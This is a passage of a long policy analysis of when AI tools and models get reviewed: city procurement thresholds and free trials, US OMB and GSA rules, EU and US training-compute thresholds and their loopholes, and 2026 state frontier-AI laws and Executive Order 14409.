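| Route into the city | Do vendors compete? | Does the city negotiate terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Government purchasing card, below the threshold | No | No, it accepts the vendor's terms |
| Free online tool | No | No, it accepts the vendor's terms |
| Donation | No | Only in some cities |
| Contract borrowed from another government | Only for the original contract, if at all | Often not |
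| New AI feature in software the city already uses | Not for the feature | Often not |

Borrowing another government's contract is sometimes reasonable. Employees told the researchers that vendors often refused to change their terms or to say whether they would train their models on city data, so a small city might do better with a contract that a larger government has already negotiated. But the larger government may have planned to use the tool differently.

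The last route is hard to block because the AI arrives after the city has signed the contract. Some vendors would not let cities turn off new features. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but other cities could not so easily give up software their offices relied on.

The full purchasing process also has problems. Vendors kept their products behind paywalls, so cities had to sign contracts before they could use the products, and the cities often didn't renegotiate later. Ordinary software reviews cover matters like security and ease of set-up, and reviewers tend to assume that a program works as designed. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give people false information.

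Acquiring a tool through a shortcut therefore doesn't always mean skipping a good review, but it does mean skipping the stages where cities have started to ask about AI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that began in San José, publishes model contract terms and a fact sheet for vendors to fill in. Cities in the study borrowed from both. Neither helps when an employee opens a free account, because the city doesn't send the vendor questions or negotiate terms.

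### Price as a stand-in for risk

Olivia, a procurement director, told the researchers that thresholds exist to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This makes sense for most city purchases. With pencils or desks, the main dangers are waste and corruption, and a city can lose more money on a large order, so a small one doesn't need ten people to score the bids.

The harm an AI tool can do depends mostly on what data people put into it and what they do with the results. Adrian, an IT director, said an employee had used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business, which the vendor could then have used to improve its models. Another city ran a $5 pilot of generative AI. Palantir's gift to New Orleans revealed the same gap in 2012, but anyone with a web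 browser can now use free tools.

High prices also protect cities unintentionally. Four of the employees described AI systems that their cities had turned down as too expensive. When a tool is free, cities can adopt it without facing either the price barrier or the review.

Governments also use other stand-ins for risk, such as the training compute behind a frontier model. *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, a guide by the same team (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), describes a more direct test that the GovAI Coalition's handbook suggests for city tools. Reviewers ask how severely a system could harm people and whether those people can opt out of it. They can approve a minimal-risk system without further review. Under this test, reviewers would probably approve a grammar checker at any price and flag a free tool that helps decide who gets housing assistance, though they would need more judgment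 than they need to check a price.

### Who sees the small purchases

In Adrian's city, departments such as the police had long operated independently and did not have to consult the IT department before buying technology. Adrian said the city had few ways to control, or even know about, purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars. Adrian's office might learn of a tool only after a department had paid for it.

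Mari, a senior IT manager in a large city, described the opposite arrangement. Mari's city sent "anything involving a company or vendor" through a central review, and even an in-kind donation needed a contract and a description of the work. The rule covers far more than Adrian's city could see, but it may still miss someone who signs up for a free chatbot and doesn't think of that as dealing with a vendor. Central review also did not guarantee good contracts. Mari was one of three employees who, after an AI system had begun causing harm, regretted how they had negotiated its contract.

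Three of the seven cities set up a separate AI review. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form or opens an IT ticket, and trained staff assess the risks, whatever the tool costs. One reviewer said a low-risk request could get approval by the next day. Some cities required more for high-risk tools, including rules for their use, public reports and regular monitoring.

Because the review is separate from purchasing, it can cover free tools. One city that Eslami and colleagues describe requires employees to submit a ticket before they use any AI system for work, paid or free, unless it is on a list of pre-approved tools. Tempe, Arizona, requires a review for every AI acquisition under a policy its council adopted in June 2023. San José reviews algorithm-based systems, but a department starts the process by submitting a procurement proposal.

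Reviewers often find AI tools through the purchasing system. Hana, an IT analyst, was confident that her city would catch any AI system because all requests passed through one online procurement system. In another city, employees tick a box on the purchase request if the product involves AI. Both methods work well for tools that someone asks to buy, but they miss tools that employees use without filing a request. One city tried to find these through an anonymous survey that asked employees which tools they already used. Such a survey probably gets more honest answers than a threat of punishment would.

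It also matters whether reviewers can refuse a purchase. Rebecca, an IT director, asked a vendor how well its model performed, and the vendor said the information was proprietary. Her city council had made AI reviews mandatory, and she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### A worked example

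In a hypothetical case, a city reviews purchases of $10,000 or more. Its housing office wants an AI tool that summarizes interviews with people applying for help with rent. The vendor offers a 90-day free trial, then charges $300 a month. After a year of these payments, the vendor asks for $60,000 to renew for the whole department.

The outcome depends on whether review follows the price, the acquisition or the first use on real applicants.

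| Event | Price rule | Acquisition rule | First-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial begins | No review | Review before the office accepts the account | Review before the tool processes a real interview |
| Payments of $300 a month begin | No review | Review if the city counts the subscription as a new acquisition | No new review unless the use changes |
| Renewal at $60,000 | Review | Review of the new contract | No new review unless the use changes |

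Under the price rule, reviewers first see the tool about 15 months after it began processing interviews. By then the city has paid $3,600. Even if the city added up the monthly payments, the total would not pass $10,000 until the 34th month. The reviewers would have plenty of evidence about how the tool works, but the vendor would already have the applicants' interviews, and the office might have stopped taking its own notes. The vendor could also avoid the review by offering a smaller renewal for $9,900.

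An acquisition rule would let a reviewer read the vendor's data terms before anyone uploads a file. A first-use rule would require the review slightly later, so the office could first test the tool on staged interviews and give the reviewer some results. The difference is small for this tool, but it would be larger if the vendor of the city's phone system added the same summaries in an update. The office would then acquire nothing new, so only the first-use rule would clearly require a review.

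The first-use rule also has a gap, because it doesn't require another review when the price rises to $60,000. A city could keep its price rule to protect public money and add a first-use rule to protect applicants. But the first-use rule would rely on the housing office to report its own use of the tool, much as San Francisco relies on its departments to report donated tools.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

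A price rule would have been useless for OpenAI's August 2025 offer to US federal agencies. For $1, each agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's AI assistant for large organizations, for a year. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced the deal (GSA, 2025). The government had previously contracted to pay $191 a year for each user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 at the old price and $1 under the new offer. OpenAI also offered unlimited use of its advanced models for an additional 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds*.

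The offer was effectively a free trial. GSA later said agencies "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". The offer still went through the purchasing system. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reports that a day earlier, GSA had added ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to a government-wide purchasing program. The program resembles a borrowed contract, in which one buyer settles the general terms for everyone. But GSA could not know what each agency's employees would use the assistant for.

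In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement to follow the trial. From October 1, agencies would pay by the amount of text they process, at half OpenAI's usual price and with no minimum order. At least one agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, planned to use more AI under the new deal. OPM said over 70% of its staff already used language models (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). It had four AI tools, so one cheap offer can't explain all of that use.

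Pricing by usage creates another problem for cost thresholds. State and local governments can buy on the same terms, so a city office could start with a bill of a few dollars. A year later, the bill could pass $10,000 because more people were using the tool, even though no one had made a new purchase that would prompt a review.

### Federal rules before purchase

Federal requirements for buying AI have no minimum price. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that directs agencies' spending and management, set them out in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), a memorandum issued on April 3, 2025. Before buying an AI system, an agency must bring together officials with different expertise to list the risks and judge whether the system is likely to have what OMB calls high-impact uses. It must also test the products on offer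 as far as practical. The contract must let the agency monitor the system and must bar the vendor from training public or commercial AI on the agency's nonpublic data without consent.

The memorandum exempts common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. The exemption applies if the public can readily buy the product and it has substantial functions besides AI. ChatGPT meets the first condition but not the second, so the memorandum probably covers it. An AI assistant added to ordinary office software could be exempt, although an employee might use it for much the same work as ChatGPT.

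M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to renewals exercised after that date. OpenAI made its dollar offer in early August, so an agency that accepted immediately was probably not yet bound by the new duties, though it could have followed them voluntarily. The memorandum is written for solicitations and contracts, so it is less clear whether it applies when an employee opens a free account.

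Both memoranda seem to remain in force, since GSA cited them in its September 2026 announcement. GSA has also written standard contract terms for AI. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers were to include these terms in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. After two rounds of public comment, a revised version became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the revised version gave government data stronger protection. EFF's legal director was uneasy that it also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways.

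### Federal rules before use

The second memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), ties review to the use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. It presumes that many uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking vehicles over time in public places and deciding who gets benefits. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its risk rules.

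Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Reviewing each use suits a general-purpose assistant better than reviewing the purchase, because an employee may use ChatGPT both to tidy up an email and to evaluate a benefits claim, and only the second use requires an impact assessment.

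Pilots are exempt from these practices if they meet four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may proceed, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
3. People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

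Because of the certification, at least one senior official should know about the pilot. Australian and Canadian police could not say the same of their Clearview trials. But OMB sets no maximum number of days or people, and chief AI officers are also supposed to promote AI in their agencies. If a federal agency ran a pilot like the one in Los Angeles, passing drivers could hardly opt out of the cameras, but the pilot could still go ahead because OMB requires an opt-out only "when possible".

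Outside a pilot, an agency can also waive a requirement if its chief AI officer finds in writing that following the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB does not require agencies to publish summaries of pilot certifications, although a pilot may appear in the agency's annual public inventory of AI uses.

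The case for these exceptions is that strict rules can keep useful tools out of government. Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI (White House, 2025). A small pilot with volunteers can reasonably need less paperwork than a system that decides benefits for everyone. The case for skipping the assessment is weaker when a pilot helps decide real people's benefits, because a wrong refusal does an applicant the same harm in a pilot as in a full system.

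Agencies can also avoid the assessment by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, OPM told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision and the AI only helps. But Eslami and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rely too heavily on AI output, even when it is wrong. A hiring manager who reads an AI summary before the application may give it more weight than the agency has documented.

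## Training compute as a trigger: the European Union and the United States

The European Union and the United States chose training compute as a stand-in for the risk of frontier models, much as cities chose price. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and it is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found that language models tend to improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, a pattern they call scaling laws.

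A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a data center full of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also restrict who buys the chips. This makes compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Compute is also more informative than a model's size, which developers measure in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. In another, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

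### Estimating compute in advance

For the most common kind of language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

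Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. Training a much larger model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in some models are only a fraction of the total.

| Threshold | 70 billion parameters | One trillion active parameters |
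|---|---|---|
| 10^23: the EU generally treats a language model as general-purpose | Above | Above |
| 10^25: the EU presumes systemic risk | Below | Above |
| 10^26: US reporting rule, since revoked | Below | Above |

The smaller model would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15. It could also cross later, because the EU's total includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the computation a developer uses to generate private training data.

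A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. An error of this size matters only for models close to a threshold. It would leave the trillion-parameter model far above the EU's threshold, but could put it on either side of the American one.

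It is harder to catch a developer that reports a false number. According to Ansari, no government has an independent technical way to verify these figures. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software that analyzes signals such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant counters would give better evidence, but they might take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

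### When the EU must hear about a model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such risks are specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU market, public safety or fundamental rights. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that models above the 10^25 threshold meet this test.

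The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies allocate computing power well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its computing use, in case later training pushes the model above it.

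Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model settles its computing budget on March 1 and starts training on March 5. It knows on March 1 that the model will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by March 15, ten days into the run. The notice must state the estimated number of operations and explain how the developer calculated it. It need not include test results, and Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

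When a model crosses the EU's threshold, the Commission gets early warning and time to prepare questions, but it doesn't decide whether the training run may go ahead, and no one outside the company has to review the model before training. The duty to notify also applies only to companies that put models on the EU market, so a developer with no plans to do so may not have to notify the Commission.

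### Duties and rebuttals

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack. Developers that give their models away have the same duties.

The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main training run and expects work on its risks to continue throughout. Most of this work is self-assessment. Under the EU's code of practice, the full risk assessment comes just before the model goes on the market.

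When a developer notifies the European Commission about a model, it can include arguments that the model is an exception. It might use test results, or forecasts based on smaller models, to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

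These exceptions may become more common. The law compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations until someone changes it. In 2023, when the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^25 operations, a model just above the threshold was close to the frontier. The case for exempting a similar model released in 2028 would be much stronger.

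The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is the law's main protection against a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But the developer of such a model would not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would first have to find out about it some other way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

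The duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these talks don't resolve its concerns, the office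 can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce risks.

In serious cases the Commission can go further. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" when a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall comes much later than a notice sent during training.

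The Commission may also lack the staff to make good use of early notices, which are useful mainly if someone has time to read them and ask about the model before release. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

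### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), this interim figure applied until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

The order covered companies that were developing such a model or showed an intent to develop one. They had to report any ongoing or planned training and the measures they took to protect it from attack. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

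Computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second were covered too. At full speed, such a cluster would take eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

Like the EU's rule, the order required companies to inform the government but not to get its permission. The government would have learned of a planned training run while the developer could still change it, but the reporting duty gave officials no power to demand changes.

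The clause on planned training was probably the most useful part of the order. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed the 10^26 threshold. A few months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two publicly available models that had. Their developers had probably planned the training, and perhaps begun it, while the order was in force. A rule that covered only finished models might have produced no reports.

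President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It had lasted less than 15 months. A president can impose a reporting duty like this more quickly than a legislature can, but the next president can revoke it just as easily.

### How many models will cross each line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross each threshold by the end of 2028. Their 90% intervals are ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

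| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

To get these figures, they projected that the total computing power used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023. At that rate, total compute increases tenfold in about 20 months. If the largest training runs grow as fast, a threshold that only the most advanced models cross today will cover fairly ordinary ones within a few years.

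The true counts could be higher, because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models. But the EU's rules would not cover all of these models. Some Chinese models may never go on sale in Europe, and some video generators may not count as general-purpose. The rules would also affect far fewer companies than models, since one developer may release several models a year.

Even so, the forecast suggests a serious problem for the EU. If the median is right and the evaluation unit does not grow, there will be more than four models above the threshold per staff member. Many will be old models that need little attention, but the staff would still have to identify them.

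### Ways to build a capable model below the line

A fixed threshold gradually covers too many models, and it can also miss dangerous ones. Pistillo and Villalobos examined techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute. They warn that their estimates of how much compute these techniques save are rough, because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure it.

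Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning measurably improves a model's performance, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended that the United States count any fine-tuning above 15% of that compute.

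The EU adds together the compute used for original training and fine-tuning if the same company does both. According to the European Commission, a different company that fine-tunes the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares the many small firms that adapt a model to a particular job, and most fine-tuning changes a model's general abilities very little.

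But the rule gives odd results for very large models. A third of the compute for the trillion-parameter model is 4 × 10^25, so another company could use almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify that model without taking on a developer's duties. The original developer would still be responsible for its own version, though it might not know what the other company had changed.

Distillation creates a different gap. A developer uses a large model to produce answers, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in ways like this can cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of ten. When they wrote, it was unclear how the EU would count distillation, but the European Commission has since decided that developers need not include the compute used to train the larger model.

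For example, a company could use the trillion-parameter model to write training text for a smaller one. If generating the text takes 10^24 operations and training the small model takes 5 × 10^24, the company counts 6 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold. It leaves out the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger model, even though the quality of the text depends on them.

The gap is probably smaller when a company distills its own model. The Commission defines a model broadly, so a developer's later work on a model usually counts as part of that model, and the duties that apply to the original may also apply to the distilled version. This reasoning does not cover a company that distills a competitor's model.

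Developers can also enlarge a small trained model and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the large one from scratch. The Commission's method works better here because it counts the compute used to train the small model. Even so, at the top of that range, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations with 2.4 × 10^24.

### Computation at the time of use

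A developer can also improve a model's results after training, without changing the model, by giving it more computing power for each question. The model can then write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce hundreds of answers from which software picks the best. This computation is called inference compute. The thresholds in the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 count none of it, as Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026).

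Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can get similar performance with about a hundredth of the training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual. By that estimate, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds, could sometimes match the trillion-parameter model.

The developer pays for training once but pays for extra inference compute every time someone uses the model. A company with millions of users can hardly spend a thousand times more on every answer, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only a few very good answers and be willing to pay for them. Inference compute therefore weakens the training-compute threshold most where a single use could do great harm.

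If a model is above the EU's threshold, its developer must keep assessing its risks after release, and that assessment should include the effects of longer reasoning. Nobody has to make that assessment for a model below the threshold unless the Commission designates the model.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave one of the fullest defenses of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), before models that reason at length became common. They proposed using a threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models, rather than the threshold, would then determine which safeguards they needed. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but argued that no other measure was as well suited to this filtering, because compute is related to capability, is available early and can be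 checked by outsiders.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to file a notice and run some tests, and in the EU it can ask for an exemption. The argument is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they may never be examined more closely. Critics such as the legal scholar Sandra Wachter also argue that a threshold encourages developers to stay just under it without making their models safer.

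These loopholes matter less for companies competing to build the best model, which have strong commercial reasons to use all the compute they can get and will usually cross 10^25 FLOP by a wide margin. They are more useful to companies a step behind, which can distill or fine-tune the leaders' models. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to identify developers about to extend the frontier, but a poor way to find everyone who has a dangerous model.

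### Moving the line or measuring something else

The simplest fix is to raise the threshold as the technology advances. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. According to Ansari, a team led by Erben has recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the higher threshold would reduce the number of models covered at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81.

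A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, a number that a regulator could plan for. But developers would need to know how much compute their competitors had used, which companies often keep secret. A moving threshold could also release models from oversight too early, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a bigger one.

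Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it. Some researchers would go further and base thresholds on risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Raman and colleagues caution that risk estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

Capability tests also come too late to trigger a notice before training. A developer can forecast the results, but the forecast can be wrong, and the developer has an interest in predicting low scores. So using compute to select which models to test works better than replacing compute with capability tests.

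*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advises lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as updating the cutoff. It suggests that the number of people who use a model could be a better measure than compute for some purposes. A user count would suit rules on reporting harms after release, but it couldn't trigger oversight any earlier, because a model in training has no users.

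*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, based on a test such as how much a company spends on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties for everything it builds, including distilled models and models that get their abilities from inference compute. These duties would apply before any particular training run began, so it would not matter exactly when a model crossed 10^25 FLOP.

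A test based on a company's spending or revenue would not cover a small firm that fine-tunes a powerful model for a dangerous purpose, and a new firm might train a frontier model before it reached the limit. Lawmakers can reduce these gaps by combining tests. California's 2025 law, for example, sets a compute threshold for models and adds duties for developers with large revenues. Spending and revenue are only indirect measures of risk, as is the price of a city's software, but a company can't lower them as easily as a vendor can lower its price by offering a free trial.

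## Review before release: US rules and proposals in 2026

A compute threshold can identify which models to review closely, but lawmakers must also decide when that review has to happen. Most American rules and proposals set the deadline at release, when a developer makes a model available to people outside the company. They differ on whether an outsider must examine the model by then and whether anyone can block its release.

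### Three state laws built on disclosure

States acted before Congress did. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's governor signed a third law in July 2026. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring describes these laws as a de facto national framework.

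SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Any covered developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

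The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to check what the companies disclose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that the law aims to produce evidence for later policies. They think California still needs a stronger group of outside evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. The law makes sense as a way to gather evidence, but it offers less protection before release, because a developer can publish its report on the same day as the model, before anyone outside has had time to read it.

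New York's law combines incident reports with a new oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The legislature had also passed a requirement for outside audits, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois then became the first state to require such audits. Its law closely resembles the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires a public report on each new frontier model and, like California's, applies most duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Each year an independent auditor must check whether the developer is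 following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

None of these laws makes a developer wait for the state's permission. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and lets buyers judge for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a model can also harm people who never use it, and they get no chance to refuse it.

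### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for looking at models before release. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer that takes part can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
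2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses early.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may get the model even later. An earlier draft suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

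The order uses capability instead of compute to decide which models it covers. A developer can count its own computing operations, but it can't run the order's capability test because the test is classified. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside the order.

The administration finished the detailed framework by August 1 and previewed it with selected technology companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

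The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On paper, the order makes review voluntary. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer can decline to take part, and one that does take part can release its model after 30 days even if officials haven't finished testing.

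In practice, companies may feel less free to decline review. TechTarget questions whether it will stay voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. About ten days after Trump signed the order, the government limited the use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic publicly disagreed, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. A developer that saw this might hesitate to skip a voluntary review. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), notes that the order sets up substantial procedures, including the NSA's test and a government-managed review window.

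If developers come to treat this review as compulsory, they will have many of the burdens of a license without its usual protections, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. A developer under informal pressure can't easily challenge it in court, and the public can't tell whether officials examined a model thoroughly or hardly at all.

### When time runs out

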